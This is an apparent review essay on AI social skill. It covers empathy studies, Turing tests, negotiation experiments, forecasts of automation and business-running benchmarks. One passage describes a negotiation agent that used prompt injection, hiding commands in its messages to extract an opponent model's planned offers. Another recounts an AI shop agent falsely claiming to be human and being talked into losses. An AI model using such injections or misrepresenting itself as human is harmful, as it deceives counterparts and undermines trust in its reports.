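*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. This effect is harder to explain by the number of facts alone, because conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. There was also no sign of a correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

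Participants in the donation experiment also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They rated it higher for stirring their emotions and helping them plan how to give, although its instructions mentioned neither. Taken at face value, these ratings suggest that the AI was also better at the social side of fundraising.

I̶t̶

### Whether this is social skill

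## Empathy, trust and negotiation

A fact can change someone's mind whoever supplies it. Comfort is different because a person who receives a condolence letter also learns that somebody sat down and wrote it. If people value that, an AI system as skilled as a human would comfort them less once they knew it was an AI.

In a rough model, the effect of a reply has two parts, the AI's lead in wording (w) and the bonus a reply gets when people believe a human wrote it (h). An AI that people recognise as an AI then beats the human by w − h, and an unlabelled one wins by w. If the AI and the human are equally skilled, w is zero and the recognised AI loses by h. Real effects may not add up this simply, but researchers have found signs of both parts.

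### Choosing between a human and an AI

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards, one marked HUMAN and one marked AI. In a typical trial, participants imagined going to tell their father how much he meant to them and finding that he had died in his sleep. They wrote three words about how they felt and picked a deck. They then read a reply that actually came from the source they had picked and rated it on seven-point scales, for example for how empathetic it was and whether it made them feel cared for.

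In the first two experiments, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies and ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI ones. The third used better human replies, some from trained crisis responders and the rest chosen as highly empathetic. In the fourth, people described six episodes from their own lives and chose whether they wanted a human or AI reply to each. They later received replies to one or two episodes, from a stranger on Prolific or from ChatGPT.

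| Experiment | Participants | Human replies from | Chose human (%) | AI's lead in ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Research assistants | 57.1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Research assistants | 57.8 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Strangers, about real episodes | 58.4 | 0.26 |

In every experiment, people preferred humans but rated the AI higher, on overall quality in the first experiment and on empathy in the others. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox.

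The preference was mild, since 57.1% is between 11 and 12 choices out of 20, and about a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth experiments chose the AI most of the time. But the format may understate the preference, because there was no penalty for picking either deck and participants with 20 turns had a reason to try both.

The ratings may also be skewed because people rated only replies from the deck they had picked, and they may have picked the AI for situations that suited it. The AI's lead was much smaller against the selected human writers than against research assistants, although the situations also differed. The AI had no reliable lead over high-quality human replies in authenticity or in how connected people felt to the writer.

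The psychologist Anat Perry argues that effort is part of what makes human empathy valuable, since people who spend emotional energy on you show that you matter to them. Participants did give higher empathy ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort. In the second experiment, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI ones. However, participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or given replies they liked higher ratings on every scale.

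### Changing only the label

In the card experiments, the words and the author changed together. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, varied only the label. Language models wrote all the replies, but some were labelled "human" and others "AI". According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic, supportive and satisfying. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than just understanding. Participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply instead of an immediate one from an AI.

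People rate comfort more highly when they believe it comes from a human. In a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which Wenger and colleagues describe, people wrote about a difficult situation in their lives and rated one reply. The experiment varied both who wrote the reply and whether it was labelled as human or AI. AI-written replies scored higher than human-written ones on every measure, but labelling a reply as human raised its ratings.

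Whether people still rate AI as more compassionate when they know it wrote a reply seems to depend on who is judging. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) asked 556 people to compare replies to other people's experiences. They rated the AI as more compassionate than crisis responders, and still rated it above human writers when told who had written each reply. But a bystander may care less than a grieving person about whether the writer felt anything. By contrast, *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) reports that readers of therapy transcripts rated them lower after learning that a machine had written the text.

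The wording itself is almost certainly good. In two experiments on relationship advice, with 641 and 500 participants, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found that people consistently rated AI-written advice higher for overall quality and for how well it seemed to understand the person. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such research, describes the same opposing effects of wording and label, and a continuing preference for humans.

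The AI label matters less for political argument, where Gallegos and colleagues found that it did not make AI messages less persuasive. A mediator has to offer both argument and sympathy. The head of engineering might readily accept an AI system's analysis of the schedule but find its sympathy about being bypassed rather empty.

### The three-party Turing test

An AI that passes for a person also gets the human bonus. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether a machine thinks with a test of whether it can imitate a person in typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's three-party design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. An interrogator chats on a split screen with two "witnesses", one human and one AI, and both try to seem human. After five minutes, the interrogator decides which one is the person. The AI's win rate is the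 share of games in which the interrogator picks it, so guessing would give 50%.

A three-party test is harder for the machine to pass than a two-party test because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human.

The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), covers 1,023 five-minute games and adds a replication with 396 games of 15 minutes. These are the AI win rates in percent.

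| AI witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 18 | 27 | 17 |

In a Turing test, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person when it was prompted to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Its overall win rate was 73% with this persona and 36% without it, although both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out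 how.

A newer model may have that ability. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same instructions as human players and asked it to write its own role prompt. They expected the model to fail because the test was in Finnish, which has relatively little training text and an everyday spoken form that differs greatly from the written one. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign that a player was human, and those who judged by language were wrong more often than right.

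But there were only 36 games, so the result is also compatible with judges who can pick the human about two-thirds of the time. The researchers had told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one clue the judges could have used.

Win rates also depend on the format. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They correctly identified their partner as one or the other 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a test with speech, in which human judges were right about 73% of the time. Voice seems to give people more information to judge by, as Thorndike would have expected.

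In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61% of cases and asked about feelings, opinions, humour and the like in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Success therefore depends largely on a narrow kind of social behaviour, matching what a stranger expects a human to be like, which a model can do without being able to comfort anyone or settle a dispute. Jones and Bergen point out that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

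### Value created and value claimed

Negotiations can be measured by their outcomes as well as by people's impressions. Suppose sales and engineering have to agree on the delivery date for a new feature and on who will answer customers' support calls about it. Each side assigns points to getting its way on each issue.

| Issue | Worth to sales | Worth to engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | 80 | 30 |
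| Being spared the support calls | 20 | 70 |

If sales and engineering split both issues evenly, each side gets 50 points, for a total of 100. If sales gets its date and takes the calls, sales gets 80 points and engineering gets 70, for a total of 150, so the trade creates 50 points of value. Negotiators find such trades by learning what matters most to the other side, largely by asking and listening.

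Value claimed is the share each side gets. Engineering could demand a part of the sales budget that is worth 20 points to either department. If it succeeded, sales would have 60 points and engineering 90, with the same total as before.

Pushing for more can backfire if it endangers the deal. If no agreement means no points for anyone, and engineering has a 90% chance of a deal at 70 points, its expected result is 63 points. If demanding 90 points lowers the chance of a deal to 65%, the expected result drops to 58.5, even though engineering does better whenever the demand succeeds.

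### Tournaments between AI agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a tournament of 180,098 negotiations between AI agents. 278 people wrote the agents' instructions, and the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, among other things. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests).

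Warm agents earned more points overall because they reached more deals, though they earned slightly less per deal than cold agents would have. Dominant agents got more out of each deal, but more of their negotiations ended without one. Warm agents also asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, both of which were associated with reaching agreement.

An earlier version of the paper describes two entries. One used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make the opposing model reveal its planned offers. It ranked first for value claimed but in the bottom 4% for its opponents' satisfaction. The other, the best all-round entry, had its agent prepare at length before the talks and keep its notes secret. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.

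If warmth works between two machines, it doesn't require shared experience. But language models learned from human text and may respond to thanks as people in that text do. Vaccaro and colleagues also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The results for human negotiators are less consistent. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites research in which warmth cost people money when they haggled over a price, and other research in which showing positive emotion helped close deals.

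### Agents bargaining for real people

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without consulting them again. The employees exchanged goods based on the results of one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

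In two of the three extra runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than Haiku did. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices.

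People hardly noticed whether Opus or Haiku was bargaining for them. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent has bargained, though it is a large part of what comforting someone is meant to achieve.

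More capable models also seem to create more value in negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in supply-chain negotiations, they realised more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal. This fits the idea that general ability contributes to social tasks, at least those with a numerical answer.

Companies already use such agents with outside partners. MIT Sloan (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among those that use them for supplier deals.

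### Humans and AI in the same negotiations

Comparisons with human negotiators are less one-sided than the persuasion contests. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of people and groups of language models play the same trading game. Both achieved similar total gains, but the models made cautious offers that other players usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Vaccaro and Curhan also cite experiments by Kirshner and colleagues in which models reached agreement more often than people did, though agreeing more often does not necessarily mean getting better terms.

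Small models have made more basic mistakes. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators settled at about $230,000, halfway between the lowest price the seller could accept and the highest the buyer could pay. Several models playing sellers revealed their lowest price early, despite instructions not to. The human negotiators' most common approach was to listen and ask sympathetic questions, which they did 30% of the time and every model did less than 5% of the time. The models included GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, which were far from the best even then, so these results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

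It is also unclear whether people bargain with an AI as they would with a person. Vaccaro and Curhan call the evidence mixed. They report that some studies found strong similarities, including Chen and Huang's on supply-chain haggling, while others found important differences, including Fu and colleagues' on alternating offers.

The best-known result against humans is from 2022, when Meta's Cicero played the board game Diplomacy. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* explains that the game attracts researchers because it leaves room for alliances, unlike chess, Go and two-player poker. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. In 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. The other players didn't know it was an AI.

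Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen later games with Cicero in 2024 and found that it was still limited at persuasion and deception. Its wins may therefore have come mostly from strategic analysis rather than social skill.

### Whether the human advantage will last

People might value a human partner for the effort, for the shared experience, or because the other person has something at stake. The evidence on effort is mixed, since participants thought the AI made more of an effort. Shared experience has better support, because Rubin and colleagues found that whether a reply was labeled as human or AI mattered most for replies about shared feeling and care.

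Having something at stake probably matters more in negotiation. A promise is more credible from someone who will suffer for breaking it, and an AI agent has no savings or career to lose. But a supplier that signs with Walmart's agent has a contract with Walmart, which does have something to lose. An organisation can back its agent's promises in this way, though it can't give the agent personal experience such as having lost a father.

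One reply to the argument from social standing is that the human bonus disappears when nobody knows who is human. This is largely right for short typed conversations. Interrogators often took GPT-4.5 for the human, and Cicero played 40 games undetected. In another study that Wenger and colleagues describe, medical professionals who didn't know who had written each answer preferred AI answers to doctors' answers in 79% of 585 cases. But an AI colleague that existed only in text would have a hard time passing as human for years.

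Undisclosed AI use could also reduce the value of human words. Rubin and colleagues found that people thought less of a supposedly human reply the more they believed that an AI had edited it. If most people write their condolences with AI, h could shrink even if nobody cares more about AI-written messages. The wording would then matter more, which favours the AI. Visits and phone calls would be harder to devalue.

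Another reply, for which there is little evidence so far, is that people will stop minding AI as they get used to it. In the Social Science Research Institute's *Q&A* about the card experiments, Cameron says that frequent AI users weren't noticeably more willing to choose AI empathy, but Wenger and colleagues cite some evidence that good experiences with AI make people less averse to its advice. Comparing frequent and infrequent users can't show how one person's preference changes. A better test would follow the same people for a year or more, with an AI system that remembers them and a friend or colleague who does too. The human replies in the card experiments all came from strangers, and Cameron suspects that people may accept clumsier comfort from someone who knows them well.

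## Forecasts and official ratings of AI social skill

The best-known early attempt to predict which work would be hard to automate is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne. They thought computers could take over almost any task if there was enough data about it, with three exceptions: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence, such as negotiation, persuasion and care. They thought computers were unlikely to replace people in these three kinds of work for another decade or two.

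Frey and Osborne considered social tasks hard for computers even in typed conversation. Programs at the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test, had so far failed to convince the judges. They attributed the difficulty to the large amount of common sense that people have but can't easily put into words. They discussed scanning and copying a human brain as one possible solution. Language models later acquired much of this common sense by learning to predict text.

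### From bottlenecks to job scores

To score each job, Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US government database of what occupations require. They picked nine of its ratings, four of which were social: noticing how others react and why, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. They and a group of machine learning researchers then read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled each 1 if existing technology could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it couldn't.

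A statistical model learned how the nine ratings related to these labels and applied the pattern to 702 occupations. It gave each occupation a number f and converted f into a probability of automation, using the same function σ as in preference training. An f of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk and made up 47% of US employment.

After training on half of the 70 occupations, the model ranked a job marked 1 above a job marked 0 about 89% of the time when both came from the other half. But the labels were the researchers' own opinions, so this result shows only that those opinions were consistent with the ratings, and doesn't test whether they were right about machines.

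Cashiers, rental clerks and telemarketers all deal with people, but Frey and Osborne still found their jobs to be at high risk of automation. They explained that such jobs don't necessarily require much social intelligence.

Employers' demand for social skill at the time fits the idea that it was hard to automate. Deming (2017) found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs that required a lot of mathematics but less social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and pay grew especially strongly in jobs that needed both mathematical and social skills. Deming argues that social skill makes coordination easier, so team members can each do what they are best at.

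These figures measure demand for human workers, so they are only indirect evidence about what machines can do. If computers took over calculation but not conversation, employers would need relatively more people who are good at conversation. Growth in health care or in teamwork could have had the same effect. The data also end ten years before ChatGPT's release.

### What AI researchers expected

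Surveys of AI researchers contain few questions about social tasks. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would outperform people at various activities. The combined estimate was an even chance that AI would do so in retail work by 2031, compared with 2026 for writing school essays and 2053 for surgery.

In a larger survey from 2023, 2,778 researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every possible task, which has to include negotiating, comforting and leading. Their combined estimate gave an even chance by 2047. The question covered social skill, but respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror.

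The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap between the two dates is hard to justify. The researchers' answers evidently depended heavily on the wording, which is a reason not to take either date very seriously.

### The OECD's ratings

The closest thing to an official rating comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) presents nine scales, which more than 50 experts helped develop over five years. Each scale has five levels, from abilities that AI has had for a long time to full human equivalence. To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of the abilities described at that level.

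The OECD experts put AI at level 3 for language and level 2 for both social interaction and problem solving, so the ratings don't clearly show that social skill lags behind analytic skill. The scales also divide up social skill oddly, because the description of level 3 for language includes advanced social reasoning.

GPT-4o and similar models got a 2 because of their strong social memory. They went no higher because they had no body, no sense of identity and only limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO also got a 2. It has a body and some basic perception and identity, but it is much worse at solving problems. The scale may be useful for tracking progress towards a complete artificial person, but it is not much help to a company choosing a mediator, because these ratings have little to do with how well a model handles a conversation.

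The ratings are also old, since they describe the AI systems of November 2024. The OECD called the indicators a beta version and promised a full version after feedback. In June 2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed a new measure of jobs but no revised ratings. A revision might not raise the social interaction rating much, because models would still have no bodies even if they conversed better.

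*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) applies the nine scales to jobs by comparing the level an occupation requires on each scale with the level AI has reached. If a job needs social interaction at level 4 and AI is at level 2, for example, AI falls two levels short on that scale. An overall gap index summarises the shortfalls, and a low number means AI is close to what the job requires. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the following results from an analysis of roughly 900 occupations.

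| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

This order is consistent with Frey and Osborne's forecasts, including the low figure for sales. But it partly follows from how the measure works, because a low AI rating for social interaction widens the gap for every job that requires more of it. The results also depend on the required levels set for each job. In a tentative analysis of teaching, the OECD judged that some tasks need social interaction at level 5, which is more than many human teachers could reliably offer.

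Wealth Professional also reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, many computer and mathematical occupations would become exposed. The OECD index therefore still rates such work as mostly beyond AI's abilities, although models now finish long programming tasks and solve famous open problems in mathematics. If its analytic ratings are that far out of date, its social ratings may be too. The OECD doesn't present the index as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on adoption, regulation and people's choices.

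### Social ability in definitions of general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depend on what counts as AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. That would include social ability, but the definition doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of factor analysis of human mental tests. Ten areas each count for 10% of the total score, and theory of mind, which is part of reasoning, counts for 2%. A few other items involve people, such as recognising facial expressions and keeping up a spoken conversation without long delays, but none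 cover persuasion, negotiation or leadership.

GPT-5 scored 57% overall and got full marks for theory of mind, where GPT-4 had got none. The sample question for theory of mind is the easy one from SimpleToM, whether Mary knows that the crisps are mouldy. The harder SimpleToM question, whether she would pay for them, is not included.

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, an area worth 10%. This area includes remembering a conversation with someone from the day before, so the zero probably matters more for sustaining relationships than the 2% for theory of mind does.

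A simple weighted score shows how little a social weakness can matter:

score = w × s + (1 − w) × a

Here s is the score for social ability, w is its weight, and a is the score for everything else. Suppose a system scores 100% on everything else but only 10% on social ability. If social ability has a weight of 2%, the system's total is 0.2% + 98% = 98.2%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this kind of average lets exceptional strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, s^w × a^(1−w), penalises weaknesses more heavily.

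| Weight of social ability | Ordinary average (%) | Geometric mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.2 | 95.5 |
| 10% | 91.0 | 79.4 |
| 50% | 55.0 | 31.6 |

If the weight is small, changing the formula makes little difference. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, so the system in the example wouldn't qualify. But newspapers would probably describe it as almost AGI, and even a system that scored 100% might be very bad at negotiating.

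Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid the problem by not adding up the scores. Their framework, written at Google DeepMind, has ten faculties, including social cognition, which covers reading social cues, theory of mind, and skills such as cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. For each faculty, the researchers would work out what percentage of people a system outperforms. If a system outperformed 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at social cognition, its strengths elsewhere would not hide the social weakness.

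The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. That is a reasonable standard for general ability but a low one for mediation, where an AI system would compete with trained professionals. Including deception also makes the score awkward to use, because a developer might want a system to do badly at it. Most of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues list social cognition among the areas with large gaps in coverage, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to build evaluations for the framework.

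### How the forecasts have done

For analytic skill, most forecasters were too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. In 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. The Riemann proof followed in November.

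The Brier score measures how wrong such a forecast was. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by December 2027. AI did, so the forecast scores (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

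Todd's examples concern mathematics, coding, revenue and the use of AI at work. Comparable forecasts about social skill are rare, and most are too vague to score. In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. By May 2026, AI had been more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversations. Altman gave no date, and whether he was right depends on what he meant by "superhuman" and "general intelligence".

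In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules require three judges to interview a computer and three people for two hours each. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute Turing tests doesn't meet those conditions, but it makes Kurzweil's date look much less optimistic than it did in 2002.

Frey and Osborne considered typed conversation too hard for machines, but by 2025 it was no longer much of an obstacle. Their forecast that machines wouldn't replace people in socially demanding occupations has held so far, though it runs until about 2033. It could continue to hold even if machines converse well, because a nurse or a head teacher does much more than converse, and patients and parents may insist on a person.

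Predictions about jobs have often been too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By August it had settled five, and only one, about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The others included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five prominent predictions are a small and biased sample, but Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment, as most forecasters expected.

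Forecasters probably underestimated AI's social skill in short typed conversations, much as they underestimated its skill in mathematics. It would be risky to assume they also underestimated how well it could lead a team or keep a client for ten years. Researchers can score persuasion and imitation within minutes, and developers can train models on quick scores. If that is why progress was faster than expected, forecasters may not be making the same error about skills whose results take years to appear.

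### Better forecast questions

A good question about social skill has to specify the human comparison group, the medium, the duration and the outcome. It should also specify whether people know they are dealing with an AI, because otherwise nobody can distinguish the effect of the AI's skill from the effect of the social status people give it.

Forecasters could estimate the chance that an AI system will match professional mediators by the end of 2029 in a trial that randomly assigns 1,200 workplace disputes to each. The mediation would take place by voice, and everyone would know whether the mediator was an AI. The AI would pass if the trial ruled out, at the usual 5% level, that its share of settlements still in force after a year was more than five percentage points lower than the humans' share. If the two were equally good and 60% of settlements lasted, the AI would have about an 80%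 chance of passing.

The forecast should be conditional on somebody running the trial, since a "no" might otherwise only mean that nobody had funded it. Similar questions could be answered at lower cost from existing records. A charity could compare AI and human phone canvassers by how many of the regular donors they signed up are still giving a year later, and a manufacturer could compare its AI agents and human buyers by how many suppliers renew the contracts they negotiated. Both would have to assign the donors or suppliers at random, because an AI given only the easy cases would seem more skilled than it is.

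## AI systems that run businesses and manage staff

Running a business takes both analytic and social skill. An owner has to work out which products make money and also keep staff and customers from leaving. Researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated companies and a few real shops, and companies have tried AI on single management tasks such as job interviews.

### CEO-Bench

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had AI agents run NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs the company for 500 simulated days. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and funding research, and a database of 19 tables covering orders, payments and support requests. The score is the cash left on the last day. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

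The agent can't see how satisfied its customers are, what they would pay, or when a competitor will improve its product. It has to infer these from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. Costs are also immediate, while the effects on revenue and reputation may take weeks to appear.

Of sixteen models given three runs each, only three ever finished with more money than they started with: Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million in its best run), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million). But Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also went bankrupt once each, and GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt twice, both times around day 190. Four other models went bankrupt in every run.

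A fixed policy that used no language model beat them all, with $15.8 million. It never changed its prices, concentrated advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusted capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues found this policy by trying many combinations of settings in the simulator and keeping the best one, while the models had to learn about the market as they spent the only $1 million they had. Still, none of the models found a strategy as good as this simple one. The policy itself earned less than 1% of the $2.2 billion that the researchers loosely estimate was possible.

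The software around a model also made a large difference. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' coding tools, where they took far fewer steps per simulated day.

### Customers who follow equations

A NovaMind customer subscribes if the product's quality is above the minimum that this customer accepts at that price. Suppose that at $30 a month one customer requires a quality of 50 and another requires 70. If the product's quality is 60, only the first would subscribe, however tactfully the agent explains the price. The simulator represents the customer relationship as a number in the formula for perceived quality, which also includes penalties for unresolved complaints and in-app advertisements. Large clients exchange offers and counter-offers with the agent, but they weigh price and quality in the same way. The agent has no tools for hiring or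 managing employees.

Chen and colleagues had a good reason for this design. In Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation, a language model played the suppliers, and an agent could profit by making them unrealistic promises. Equations can't be exploited this way, but a test built on them measures analysis and planning far more than skill at dealing with people.

The score also leaves out the value of customers who would have stayed after day 500. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base, then lost all of it about halfway through. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Two of the three successful companies therefore ended with money but no customers, which few real owners would call good management. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the end.

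### CEO Arena

In CEO-Bench, each agent has the market to itself apart from a programmed competitor. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, put eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days, each with $500,000 in cash. The agents set prices, order stock, pay for marketing and research, and submit sealed bids for large orders. The probability that a customer buys from company A is

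P_A = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_0) + e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + …)

Here v_A and v_B measure how attractive each company's offer is, and v_0 measures how attractive it is to buy nothing. With two companies at v = 1 and v_0 = 0, each gets 42% of customers and 16% buy nothing. If A improves its offer to v = 2, it gets 67% and B drops to 24%. Most of A's gain comes from B, and the rest from people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

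A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value. Every contestant ran a company 24 times, in markets with varying opponents and random events.

| Rank | Contestant | Mean score ($ thousands) | Bankruptcy rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 116.9 | 0 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.0 | 0 |
| 4 | Rule-based policy | −47.3 | 0 |
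| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.8 | 0 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.3 | 12.5 |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.4 | 12.5 |
| 9 | Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.9 | 37.5 |

Three models beat the rule-based policy this time, although Qwen made a small profit that became a loss in some repeated runs. The policy was also a fairer comparison than the one in CEO-Bench, because Yan and colleagues had chosen it in a separate set of simulated markets. About two-thirds of all companies lost money. Some low scores may reflect trouble with the software, since an agent that failed to submit its decisions properly had to keep its previous ones.

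Doubao Seed 1.8 finished in the top three of Social Arena, where people judged how well models replied in social situations. It came last here, bankrupting the company more than a third of the time. This is only one case, but it shows that a model can write considerate replies and still run a business badly.

The researchers also reran each market with the rule-based policy in place of the model, to find out how the model affected its rivals. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the policy did, and the other seven companies together did $350,000 better. GPT-5.6 Sol earned $132,000 more than the policy, but its rivals did $221,000 worse, perhaps because it took more of their orders. A high score can therefore come from running a company well or from harming its rivals, though in a real market the people harmed might remember it.

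### From vending machines to a shop

Andon Labs, a startup that looks for failures in AI agents, had installed seven office vending machines by the summer of 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers and took customers' requests over the messaging service Slack. Humans restocked the machines.

The best-known of these early shops was Project Vend, in Anthropic's lunchroom. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that an agent called Claudius lost money there, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A later version with a better model and proper sales software had few loss-making weeks, but Anthropic still found it naive about contracts and impostors. At the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded another such agent to give away all its stock.

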